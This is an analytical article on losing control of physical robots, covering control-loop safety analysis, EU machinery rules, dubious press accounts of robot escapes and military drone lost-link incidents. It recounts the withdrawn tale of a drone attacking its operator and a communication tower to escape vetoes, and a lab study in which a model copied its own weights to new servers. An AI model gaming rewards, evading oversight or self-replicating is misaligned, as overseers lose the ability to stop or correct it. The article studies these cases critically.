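# Loss of control over physical robots: cases, containment and analysis

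## What control over a robot consists of and how it is lost

Loss of control over a robot means that the people who made or operate it can no longer govern what it does. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself or other things under the direction of a computer. Factory arms, warehouse carts, drones, driverless taxis and humanoids are all robots. When an AI system does the perceiving and steering, engineers call it embodied AI. Responsibility usually lies with the maker, which designs, builds and updates the robot, and the operator, which runs it day to day, though one company may do both.

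Safety engineers and AI risk researchers mean very different things by "loss of control". Safety engineers, who work on aircraft, chemical plants and factory machinery, mean that a system has left the bounds within which it is safe. Researchers on AI risk often mean something much larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) traces that larger worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and notes that for some experts today it extends to human extinction. A cart that rolls into a car park is a loss of control in the engineers' sense but falls far short of the larger one. The engineers' meaning is the better starting point for robots because it divides control into parts that one can check separately.

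### Four abilities

People who control a robot can do four things. They can direct it, which means setting its task and keeping it to that task. They can stop it with a remote command or an emergency stop, a control that halts dangerous motion at once. They can find and retrieve it. They can also change its software so that a fault they have seen does not recur.

An operator can have some of these abilities without the others. If a drone's command radio fails but its tracking beacon still works, the operator can find the drone but can't direct it. Hospital staff may be able to steer and stop a delivery robot while only its maker can change the program, and if the maker goes bankrupt, perhaps nobody can. An underwater robot that shuts down on command in deep water may still be lost.

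European law already contains a version of each. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, as published in the Union's law database (EUR-Lex, 2026), requires makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep them within their "defined task and movement space" and to make it possible to correct them at all times. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. An autonomous mobile machine must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that gives a person at a distance a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement. The machine may not run without this function. The regulation limits that person to starting the machine, stopping it or sending it to a safe position, because the machine's own control system must keep performing its safety functions even while it carries out a remote order. According to a compliance guide, The Art of Service's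 *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)*, the rules apply from 20 January 2027.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This covers three of the four abilities. It omits finding and recovering, presumably because the Code's drafters had in mind software on a company's servers, which doesn't need to be physically retrieved.

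### The control loop

Safety engineers describe control as a loop. In the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a machine, and sensors on the machine send feedback. The controller uses the feedback to form a picture of the machine's state, called the "process model", and a decision rule selects the next command based on that picture.

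A controller chooses its commands using its process model, which is its picture of the machine's state, so it can give the wrong command when that picture is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft computer that disables the thrusters in mid-air because its process model places the craft on the ground. Leveson and Thomas give a subtler example, in which an aircraft lands and its anti-skid system pulses the brakes, making the wheel-speed signal drop briefly to zero. The automatic brake controller's process model then shows the aircraft as stopped, so the controller gives no brake command while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway. No part has broken, and the sensor reported the wheel speed correctly.

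Accidents of this sort are the reason for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method the handbook teaches. Analysts using STPA start with the commands and work out when each would be dangerous, whereas older techniques involve starting with a component failure and tracing its consequences. STPA can therefore also reveal hazards that *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies the method to a medical robot, describes as unsafe interactions between components that work correctly.

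Control loops can also be layered. A robot's onboard computer controls its wheels, the operator's staff control the onboard computer, and the maker's engineers can rewrite the program that both depend on. In a diagram of these layers, each downward link means only that someone has built a channel for commands. Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure "does not assume obedience", and sometimes a robot should disobey, as when a driverless cart is ordered to drive into a person.

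### Four ways a command can be unsafe

STPA sorts dangerous commands into four categories. The controller may fail to give a command that is needed, or it may give one that is harmful in that situation. It may give a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The command may also stop too soon or last too long.

A hypothetical warehouse shows how they differ. A driverless cart carries pallets down an aisle that ends at a gate, and lorries reverse in the yard beyond. The cart is programmed to drive until its scanner detects an obstacle and then turn round. For months the shut gate has been that obstacle, but one morning somebody leaves it open. A fleet computer in the office receives the cart's position by radio and can send it a stop command. The hazard, which in STPA means a dangerous state of the whole system, is the cart being among the lorries.

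Suppose first that no stop command is sent. The gate has no sensor, so the fleet computer's map shows it shut even though it is open, and nothing in the program triggers a stop. The cart drives out through the gate. An engineer would find no broken part, because the scanner, the radio and the program all worked as designed.

Suppose a supervisor sees the cart on a camera and presses stop when it is halfway across the yard. The cart halts at once, in the path of a reversing lorry. Ten metres earlier, the same command would have been right. This is why Leveson and Thomas insist that an analyst always write down the context along with the command. They point out that engineers would never have included a command that was dangerous in every context. They also put commands of the wrong strength or direction in this category, such as braking so lightly that the cart only slows.

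A sensible rule and a valid stop command can still fail if the command comes too late. Suppose the cart travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 0.75 metres. Suppose also that the operator adds a rule to send a stop when a cart comes within six metres of the gate. The command must then take effect within (6 − 0.75) / 1.5 = 3.5 seconds. But the fleet computer receives positions only every five seconds. If the cart crosses the six-metre line just after one report, it travels another 7.5 metres before the next. It is then 1.5 metres beyond the gate when the brakes come on and 2.25 metres into the yard when it stops. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for AI coding agents inside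 a software company, where slow monitoring can defeat an otherwise sound intervention. The order of commands matters too, because if the fleet computer can also close the gate and does so before it stops the cart, the gate comes down on the cart.

The last category, duration, covers commands that end too soon or last too long. The aisle slopes gently towards the yard. The fleet computer applies the brake in time but releases it after two seconds, and the cart rolls out under its own weight. It could also hold the brake for too long, such as for an hour while staff try to push the cart out of the way of an ambulance. The category applies only to commands that have a duration. If the designers had used separate "brake on" and "brake off" commands, the rollout would count as a "brake off" given too early.

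Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be the hardest categories when an AI system acts faster than its human controllers. The reason may be that, as with the cart, the supervisor's reaction time adds to the radio delay.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This is plausible as a claim about commands, because a controller either sends a command or does not, and a command it sends can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But it does not mean that an analyst will find every danger. Barrett and colleagues say that no hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee this, and Carlucci and colleagues add that two analysts working from the same documents would probably draw different control structures.

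In other accidents, the controller chooses the right command but the robot fails to carry it out because the radio drops the command, the brake does not respond, or the brake grips but the wheels slide on a wet floor. The handbook treats these separately, together with cases in which a machine reacts as if it had received a command that nobody sent. For each link, it also includes checking whether an adversary could cause the same result by blocking, faking or injecting a signal.

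### Malfunction, runaway, takeover and loss of control in the strict sense

With the loop in hand, one can separate four events that ordinary speech runs together.

A malfunction is wrong behaviour by a robot that people can still correct, as when a cart goes the wrong way but stops when somebody presses stop. A runaway is a machine that keeps moving after its operator can no longer direct or stop it, whatever the cause, even a flat battery in the operator's handset. The Machinery Regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, requires makers to fit remote-controlled machinery with devices that stop it automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. This turns most potential runaways on the ground into stoppages, but an aircraft cannot simply halt where it is.

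In a takeover, the control loop still works, but an intruder sends the commands and receives the feedback. The Regulation also covers this case by requiring that remote-controlled machines respond only to signals from the intended control units and that control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives a strict definition of loss of control: scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". A hijacked robot does not meet this definition, because the intruder controls it. Neither does a drone that flies on until its fuel runs out, because its owners can recover it or its wreckage at modest cost. The definition also covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a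 wide variety of tasks, which excludes a cart's navigation program.

| Event | Direct | Stop | Find and recover | Change the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runaway | No | No | Usually, once its energy is gone | Usually, after recovery |
| Takeover | The intruder can | The intruder can; the operator perhaps by hand | Depends on whether the operator can still locate it | Either party, depending on who holds access |
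| Strict loss of control | Nobody | Nobody | At extreme cost, if at all | At extreme cost, if at all |

Some definitions are broader. Carlucci and colleagues report definitions ranging from permanent loss of human oversight to temporary deviations from intended behaviour, and a proposal from Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, to treat loss of control as a spectrum. Their own definition, written for AI systems inside a developer's company, depends on whether people can still constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes in time to prevent serious harm. The loosest definitions would cover the cart at the open gate and nearly every recorded robot accident, which is a good reason to keep the strict sense separate when discussing robots. Bengio and colleagues likewise separate their scenarios from present cases of AI behaving in unintended ways. Their scenarios require a system with the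 capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that provides the opportunity. A runaway cart with a broken radio has neither the capability nor the propensity.

### Limits that come with a body

A robot also has limits that a program does not, and these provide much of its containment when the commands fail.

A mobile robot runs on stored energy. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to provide an easily accessible device for disconnecting the battery, but this helps only if somebody can safely reach the machine. Otherwise, people have to wait for the battery to run down, which can take a long time. If the invented cart ran for eight hours on a charge at its steady 1.5 metres per second, it could in principle cover 43 kilometres. The Regulation already covers machines that drive themselves to charging stations, and requires makers to prevent collisions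 on the way. A robot that can recharge itself like this could keep running indefinitely unless somebody switches off the charger.

A robot's body is in one place at a time, so people can fence that place. The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, to carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or to do both where the risks call for it. A fence does not contain a robot if the gate is open. People can also go to the robot and stop it by force if they know where it is, which is why finding is one of the four abilities. But the program that steers a robot may run partly on a distant server and steer a thousand others at the same time, so seizing one body does not stop the rest.

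Wear also limits a robot, which will eventually stop moving without mechanics to replace its tyres, joints and bearings. This is the slowest of the limits and the least reassuring, because wear also affects the brakes and sensors. Leveson and Thomas list degradation over time among the reasons why a correct command is not carried out properly or feedback is misleading. A neglected robot may therefore become harder to stop some time before it becomes unable to move.

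Finally, a robot cannot copy its body, since a second one requires steel, motors, chips and a factory to assemble them. Software can in principle copy itself easily. Bengio and colleagues describe at least one laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers the code and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that researchers had presented to it as its own. In February 2026, however, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of replicating unaided, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. A single robot on its own is therefore a poor candidate for loss of control in the strict sense. Somebody or something would have to keep it charged, repaired and hidden, or its program would have to move to other hardware, where a search for the robot would not find it.

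## Robot escapes reported in the press, and what the evidence shows

Newspapers have reported robots escaping from a science centre in England, a laboratory in Russia and a showroom in China. The English robot probably did get out, much as reporters described, but the Russian escape may have been a publicity stunt, and the Chinese one was an arranged experiment. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference about a drone that killed its operator, but the drone did not exist.

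### Gaak at the Magna science centre

In June 2002 Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor and a judge on the British television show *Robot Wars*, was working on an experiment with learning robots at the Magna science centre in Rotherham. Twelve robots had been competing there in front of visitors since March. Some were "predators" that hunted the others. One of the predators, Gaak, was about two feet tall.

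Higgens (2002), in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition*, reported the escape for the *Independent* the day after it happened. Sharkey left Gaak in a small makeshift paddock outside the arena and returned 15 minutes later to find that it had forced its way out. It had gone down an access slope and through the front door, and had reached the main entrance to the car park when a visitor nearly drove over it.

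Higgens names the visitor, Dan Lowthorpe of Sheffield, and Neowin's *Robot makes a dash for its life* reports that the motorist told the BBC much the same thing. So someone with no apparent tie to the project saw the robot outside, but nobody seems to have seen it leave the paddock. Sharkey, who said the robots were "becoming more intelligent by the day", had an exhibition to promote. Lemonodor's *'Thinking' Robot In Escape Bid* (2002) replied "Uh huh" to a quote in which the scientists professed amazement.

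A longer version of the journey appeared in a 2016 post on the Oxford Politics Blog, in which Gaak followed a barrier to a gap, passed through it and crossed the car park to the M1 motorway. Higgens reports that the robot stopped at the car park's entrance, and he doesn't mention a motorway. The post uses the episode to argue that learning machines are unpredictable and that armies should therefore be wary of weapons that learn. That may be good advice, but the episode is poor evidence for it because a robot that had learned nothing could have made the same trip.

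### Why a gap is enough

Gaak could have escaped by following the same rule as the hypothetical warehouse cart that left through its open gate: drive until something is in the way, then turn. The rule includes no destination and is the same inside a pen and outside it. A robot following it will drive around a closed pen indefinitely, but if the pen has a gap, the robot will eventually drive out.

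A robot wandering at random may well find a gap in its fence within 15 minutes. Suppose it is in a square paddock four metres on a side, with a 0.8-metre gap in the 16 metres of fence. If each crossing of the paddock takes it to a random point on the fence, its chance of reaching the gap is 0.8 / 16, or 5 per cent. If each crossing takes ten seconds, it makes 90 crossings in 15 minutes. The chance that it misses the gap on all of them is 0.95 to the power of 90, or about 1 per cent. These dimensions are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. With a gap half as wide, the robot still gets out about nine times in ten. A robot that follows walls is even more likely to get out, because the fence leads it to the gap.

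Once outside, the robot is unlikely to come back through the gap, because the gap is small compared with the space around it. Someone who sees the robot only at the end of its trip, in the car park, can easily assume it was heading there all along. Press coverage adds to this impression because newspapers don't report the hours a robot spends bumping into a fence.

Gaak's training may have made it better at driving, which could have helped it find a way through sooner. Nothing in the reports requires assuming that it also wanted to leave.

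Even simpler machines have also gone astray. Tech Monitor reported on Rogerr, a robot entered for a half-marathon in Berkshire, which its designer Kevin Warwick had programmed to follow an infrared beam worn at his waist. It set off after the sun instead, hit a kerb and damaged its wheels. In control-loop terms, Rogerr's process model was wrong because it identified the sun as the runner. The Magna centre also lost a robotic airship, according to a news report copied into a forum thread, *The robots are loose!... Well, one, anyway*. The 13-foot craft floated off while two technicians were moving it, and the centre had to warn Manchester and Sheffield airports. The airship carried a computer for avoiding obstacles, but a freak gust of wind seems to have caused the escape.

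### Promobot IR77 in Perm

Promobot, a company in the Russian city of Perm, makes a snowman-shaped robot meant to greet and guide people in public places. In June 2016 it announced on its blog that a prototype, IR77, had escaped. Live Science's *Artificially Intelligent Russian Robot Makes a Run for It … Again* reports the company's account that engineers were testing a positioning system that lets the robot avoid collisions while driving itself, and someone left a gate open. The robot travelled about 50 metres to the street, lost power and blocked a lane of traffic for about 40 minutes. Gizmodo's *Robot Captured After Escaping Lab in Mad Dash for Freedom* describes a video in which cars steer carefully around the robot until a police officer investigates and a lab member steps in.

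The first half of this account is plausible. Under the wandering rule, a robot running a collision-avoidance test could leave through an open gate. The robot's earlier videos show it moving at about one mile an hour. At that speed it would cover 50 metres in less than two minutes, so staff could easily have missed it.

Chris Mills, a technology journalist, raised the doubts in BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt*. Atlas Obscura's *Is the Internet's Favorite Robot a Fraud?* later put several such doubts to Promobot's founder, Aleksei Iuzhakov, who answered each one, some more convincingly than others.

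Mills's most striking point was that the robot's screen and face are lit in the photographs, although its battery had supposedly died. Iuzhakov replied that separate batteries power the display and the motor, which is a sensible design and, if true, answers the objection. Mills also noted that earlier videos showed the robot only on smooth, level floors, whereas street-level images of the escape route show slopes and kerbs an inch or two high. Iuzhakov said the robot could jump kerbs of up to four centimetres, which covers most of that range but not a two-inch kerb, which is about five centimetres high.

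Iuzhakov's explanation of the photographs was less convincing. They had been stripped of metadata, the embedded record of when and with what camera a picture was taken. He said the upload had removed it, but Mills found metadata intact in pictures from the company's earlier posts. Mills also couldn't find a single video uploaded by a bystander, which is odd because the robot had held up traffic on a city street at midday. The coverage originated from two sources, Promobot's own website and Central European News, an agency that other journalists had accused of selling false stories. It would also be quite a coincidence for the robot's motor to fail during the short time it was in the road.

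The company also had a new model to promote. Live Science notes that the escape came a week after Promobot announced plans to present its next model in the autumn. Within days, *The Mirror* reported a second escape attempt, made after engineers had reprogrammed the robot, and quoted co-founder Oleg Kivokurtsev as saying, "I think we might have to dismantle it." This seems inconsistent with the company's blog, which called the first escape a successful test of the navigation system. Promobot soon emailed journalists about letters from around the world begging it to spare "the robot with a character". In further emails that summer, it pitched stories about a Promobot that played Pokémon Go and one that lectured its makers on human arrogance.

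Mills correctly wrote that none of this proved the escape was staged, and the robot did stand in a road. But the missing metadata, the missing bystanders and the run of sequels make a stunt the more likely explanation. The second attempt has weaker support than the first because it seems to rest on the company's word alone. A magazine article on Pocketmags nevertheless presents IR77 as a persistent escape artist whose computer remembered the way out, and refers to the robot's "intentions". A navigation system that stores its routes might repeat one, but that would be a software fault.

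Even by Promobot's account, the loss of control was modest. Its engineers mainly lost track of the robot for about 40 minutes, when it was 50 metres away.

### Erbai and the showroom robots

By late November 2024, a surveillance clip on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had drawn more than 30 million views. In it, a small white robot called Erbai approaches some larger robots parked along the wall of a darkened exhibition hall and asks whether they are working overtime. One replies that they never get off work and that it has no home. Erbai says, "Then go home with me," and a dozen robots eventually follow it to the exit.

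The Star's *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears* (2024), a reprint from the *South China Morning Post*, reports how the Hangzhou start-up Erbai, which made the robot of the same name, explained the incident. Developer Mao Feifei said he had programmed the robots to treat "home" as the hall's exit and to go there on the command "go home". A person then told Erbai to bring the others home. Mao's colleague Hai Wei said generative AI had produced the conversation and nobody had rehearsed it.

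These statements are compatible because a language model can improvise the chat about overtime while the command and the destination stay fixed. The robots moved in response to the command, not the chat that frightened viewers.

Other outlets made the episode sound more like a break-in. Gulf News' *Caught on video* reports that the Shanghai company behind the larger robots confirmed that Erbai had gained access to their internal operating protocol and permissions. It also reports that Erbai's maker had asked the Shanghai company beforehand whether it would let its robots be abducted, and that the company had agreed, so the access was part of the arrangement. Gulf News names the maker as Unitree, a much better-known Hangzhou robot company, which conflicts with the *Post*'s report. It also says the companies denied staging the scene, while Deccan Herald reports that the maker said the whole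 scene was staged as a test. Whether or not the scene counts as staged, people chose the destination, gave the order and cleared it with the other robots' owner, so there was no loss of control.

### The drone that killed its operator

*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) is the Royal Aeronautical Society's write-up of its air combat conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. In a passage that Willison (2023) copied to his blog, it attributes an account of "one simulated test" to one of the speakers, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In this account, a drone's AI had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. Training had rewarded the AI for destroying sites, so it treated each no-go as an obstacle and attacked the operator. Jalopnik's *Colonel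 "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying that the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

On 2 June the Society added a notice to its report, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he added, "nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible. PC Gamer reversed its own headline with *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had conducted no such simulations (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force may have run, but it noted that the story's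 only source had withdrawn it.

Penalizing a drone for killing its operator still leaves it other ways to block a veto, such as destroying the tower. This is a fair warning to anyone who designs such a scoring system, but it assumes that the drone may fire without an order, which the retellings leave out. If the drone needed a positive "go" for each launch, destroying the tower would prevent it from attacking any remaining targets. The EU's rule that remote-controlled machines must stop when their validation signal lapses works on the same principle. Experiments would be needed to show whether training would produce a drone that works out that it should destroy the tower, and Hamilton had none to report.

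### Telling an incident from a story

Readers can start assessing an escape story by looking for a witness with no tie to the robot's maker and checking what that person saw. Lowthorpe could confirm that Gaak was in the car park, but not how it got there. Video is a poor substitute for a witness because it can be faked. DW examined a clip that supposedly showed armed Unitree humanoids at a shooting drill in China and found that it was AI-generated. One post of the clip had drawn over 1.5 million views.

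Logs are better evidence than witness accounts because they can settle points that witnesses miss. A voltage log would show whether Promobot IR77's motor battery ran flat in the road, and a command log would show whether somebody had steered it there. But the maker usually holds the logs, so they are strong evidence only once an outsider has examined them.

Investigations also look for mundane explanations, such as operator error. At a trade fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a robot smashed a piece of glass and injured a visitor. According to The Star, the organiser later said that the robot's operator had pressed "forward" instead of "reverse". That is very plausible, though an organiser may also prefer to blame one person's mistake rather than a fault in the machine or the layout of the hall. An entry in an incident database is weaker evidence than an investigation. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions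 and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) lists humanoids that lost control, hit barriers, thrashed about and broke at the waist during preparations for two events in August 2026. The entry's summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, gives the cause only as "technical failures". The entry is useful for finding the news reports, but it doesn't establish why the robots fell.

It also matters who gained from the publicity. Promobot and Erbai's maker had products on the way, and Magna had an exhibition. The news outlets gained too, as Atlas Obscura's writer half admits when she recalls repeating the Promobot story without a hedge. A motive is a reason to examine the other evidence more strictly, though it doesn't prove a hoax, since a company can profit from a genuine accident. By the same reasoning, an account that embarrasses its source deserves more trust, which is one advantage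 of the official records on military drones that flew on without their operators.

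## Military drones that flew on without their operators

A drone in flight cannot simply halt, so its maker programs in a response for when the command connection fails, which pilots call a lost link. Lost links are routine for military drones, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* notes that crews almost always regain control soon afterwards. A modern drone normally becomes a runaway only if the link fails and then the program that should take over fails too.

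### What a drone does when its link fails

A drone's ground station sends it commands, and the drone sends back telemetry, such as its position. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, defines a lost link as the pilot's loss of positive control because a necessary datalink has failed. The drone's computer then follows a stored procedure, which typically returns the drone to base, where a line-of-sight radio can reconnect with it.

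To return, the drone must be able to determine its position, have enough fuel and avoid mountains and other traffic. Designers also have to decide how soon it should turn back. Fern and colleagues modelled existing procedures in which a drone flying at 110 knots turned back either one or eight minutes after losing its link. Waiting gives the crew time to restore contact and warn air traffic control. But in seven more minutes the drone flies almost 13 nautical miles further out, and it has to fly the same distance back.

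A drone can instead circle where it is, which keeps it in a known place while the crew repairs a radio or moves to another ground station. But circling won't help if a mountain is blocking the signal, and the fuel eventually runs out. Landing at once ends the flight soonest and suits a helicopter, which needs little space. But the computer may not be able to distinguish a field from a playground, and a fixed-wing drone needs a runway or a stored emergency site. The drone can also continue on its planned route, which air traffic controllers already know. However, the route may take it further from its crew, and conditions may have changed since it was planned.

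Fern and colleagues tested how much the choice of procedure matters to air traffic controllers. Twelve retired controllers managed a simulated busy sector near Los Angeles with one drone in it. In separate runs, the drone turned back early, turned back late, kept to its course, made an emergency landing or had no trouble. Aircraft came too close to each other (within three nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically) an average of 0.6 times per run, with no significant difference between the conditions, though twelve people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The results suggest that controllers can cope with any of these procedures when the drone follows it and the operator tells them what is happening, as was always the case in the simulation. The study didn't test what happens if the drone does something else. At the time, the United States had no standard procedure, and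 operators agreed on one with the aviation authority for each aircraft and mission.

All these procedures also need a working aircraft. In June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire in the engine compartment of a Predator, a propeller-driven surveillance and attack drone. U.S. Air Force investigators concluded that the fire damaged the data link as well as the electrical and flight control systems, so the Predator could not fly its lost-link procedure.

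Investigators sometimes can't establish whether a drone that lost contact fell within minutes or flew on for hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) describes a Predator that lost contact in May 2009 and did not return to its base. Nobody found a crash site. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) covers another that lost its satellite link about 16 hours into a mission. Sixteen months later, the Air Force still did not know where it was.

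### The target drone over Los Angeles, 1956

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched an unmanned F6F-5K Hellcat from Point Mugu, on the California coast, as the target for a missile test over the Pacific. The aircraft, a Second World War fighter converted to radio control, soon stopped responding to its controllers and made a climbing turn towards Los Angeles.

The Hellcat seems to have had no lost-link procedure. The Navy relied instead on the empty ocean and an armed control plane. The ocean offered no protection once the drone had turned inland. Pageant's *The Battle of Palmdale* (1957), a magazine account from the following May, reports that the control plane's pilot, J.J. Kurowski, fired 200 rounds at the drone and missed. He had instructions to fire only over water, and his plane was barely faster than the Hellcat. Later accounts such as the Los Angeles Times' *'Battle of Palmdale'*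 leave Kurowski out, but *Pageant* names him and attributes the explanation to the Navy, so the shooting probably happened.

The Navy then called the Air Force, which sent two F-89D Scorpion jets. Each carried 104 unguided rockets, meant for firing in bulk at formations of Soviet bombers. The X-Hunters' *F6F-5K Accident*, by the researchers who located the wreck in 1997, explains why the attack went badly. A design fault stopped the jets' automatic system from launching rockets in a turn, and the drone was turning almost continuously. The crews switched to manual fire but had no gun sights, because the Air Force had removed them a month earlier.

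The crews fired all 208 rockets without bringing the Hellcat down. According to Pageant, the Air Force claimed one hit and one possible hit, and said the rockets had been fired too close to the target to arm. Peter Merlin, one of the researchers who found the wreck, says in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday* that none of the rockets hit.

Newspaper reports collected in a U.S. Naval Institute post say the rockets started three large brush fires, which together burned about 600 acres and came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. A rocket fragment flew through the front window of a house in Palmdale and ended up in a kitchen cupboard. Another rocket exploded in front of a car, but nobody was hurt. The Hellcat ran out of fuel after almost two and a half hours and crashed in the desert, cutting three power lines on the way down. According to the Los Angeles Times, a failed transmitter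 on the ground or a broken receiver in the aircraft may have caused the loss of radio control.

Merlin defends the decision to shoot, arguing that the Navy could not have known the drone would miss the city. This is fair, and the crews did wait for emptier country before firing. But trying to shoot down the drone did far more harm than the drone did.

### The Reaper near the Tajik border, 2009

Early on 13 September 2009, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a larger armed successor to the Predator, lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan, on a course that would have taken it out of the country. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says only that a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" to down it in a remote area, where it hit a mountainside without injuring any civilians.

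Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* gives a fuller account, based on a *New York Times* report about military documents that WikiLeaks published. Ground controllers in the United States tried repeatedly to regain control as the Reaper headed for Tajikistan. As a last resort, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, which destroyed the Reaper's engine with a missile. One controller then regained control at the last minute and deliberately steered the Reaper into the mountain.

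The Register, by contrast, says that the operators never regained control and that the fighter shot the Reaper down. The documents' version is more likely to be right, because it is more specific and explains why the Reaper hit a remote mountainside. If so, the link came back when the aircraft had no engine, and the controller could choose only where it crashed.

The lost-link procedure should have turned the Reaper away from the border long before then. The Register says the drone failed to follow its safety protocols but doesn't say why. The Air Force said at the time that a board would investigate.

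### The Fire Scout heading for Washington, 2010

The case of the MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter weighing over 3,000 pounds, is clearer because the Navy recovered the aircraft intact and found the fault. On 2 August 2010, operators lost their link to it about 75 minutes into a test flight from the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland. Its program should have returned it to base, according to FlightGlobal's *AUVSI* (2010), but it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington.

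The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link procedure, causing it to abandon the procedure. The program may, for example, count the seconds since the last signal and start the procedure at a set limit. A command arriving at that limit could cancel the procedure, and a faulty program might never start counting again. In STPA terms this is a timing hazard, since the same command would have been harmless a few seconds earlier. Testers could easily miss a fault that depends on such exact timing, and the whole MQ-8B fleet had flown only a little over 1,000 hours since December 2006.

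Other safeguards worked. The helicopter's transponder automatically signalled to air traffic control that it had lost communications, and the Navy stayed in touch with the aviation authority. The operators then switched to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at Webster Field, part of the same base.

Reports disagree about what the Fire Scout should have done. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) says its program told it to circle, while Phelps, in *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*, says it should have landed. The best evidence is a Navy spokesman's statement, quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, that the program should have returned it to the airfield immediately "to land safely". This fits FlightGlobal's account and partly fits Phelps's. The Register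 says drones normally circle in such cases, so Engadget may have wrongly assumed that the Fire Scout was programmed to do the same.

The reported distances of 23 miles and 20 nautical miles are the same, but the reported times differ. ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) says the helicopter was out of control for roughly 30 minutes, while DefenceTalk's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* says 20. These times imply average speeds of 46 and 69 miles per hour, both plausible for a helicopter.

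Admiral James Winnefeld, who headed the joint US-Canadian air defence command, was watching from an operations centre. DefenceTalk quotes him asking whether to let the helicopter run out of fuel and "hopefully crash in a farmer's field" or to shoot it down. His command was about to launch F-16s when the link came back. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* says the helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington, or 35 to 52 minutes away at those speeds.

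The Navy restricted how Fire Scouts could fly and wrote a software fix. It also moved the test flights to Yuma, Arizona, and planned to resume them on 20 September, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). Moving the flights was sensible because it could reduce the risk even if the software still had undiscovered faults.

### The Shadow that reached Colorado, 2017

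On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched an RQ-7 Shadow, a 450-pound surveillance drone, from a catapult. They lost their link to it almost at once. On 9 February, a hiker found the drone, missing a wing, in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado.

Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* explains that the Shadow drone's 77-mile range is the reach of its ground station's radio, and that the drone can stay in the air for nine hours. The article still treats it as a mystery that the drone flew eight times that range. Radar tracked the drone for about 400 miles in five hours and ten minutes, an average of 77 miles per hour. At that speed it would have covered the remaining 232 miles in another three hours, for a total of just over eight.

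The Shadow therefore came down with little or no fuel left. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2017) infers from the lack of a fire that the drone flew until its tank was empty. The timing fits, though the drone could also have hit high ground with a little fuel left.

The Shadow's software should have sent it back to the launch point or made it circle while it waited for the link to return. It did neither, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on policy for unmanned systems, told Stars and Stripes that the emergency programming may have failed. He thought it reasonable to suppose that the drone kept flying in the direction it last pointed. That would explain how far it flew, but the radar track shows it flying east into New Mexico and then turning sharply north. Wind might push a drone off course gradually, but it would not normally cause a 90-degree turn. A stored waypoint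 or a fault in the navigation system seems more likely.

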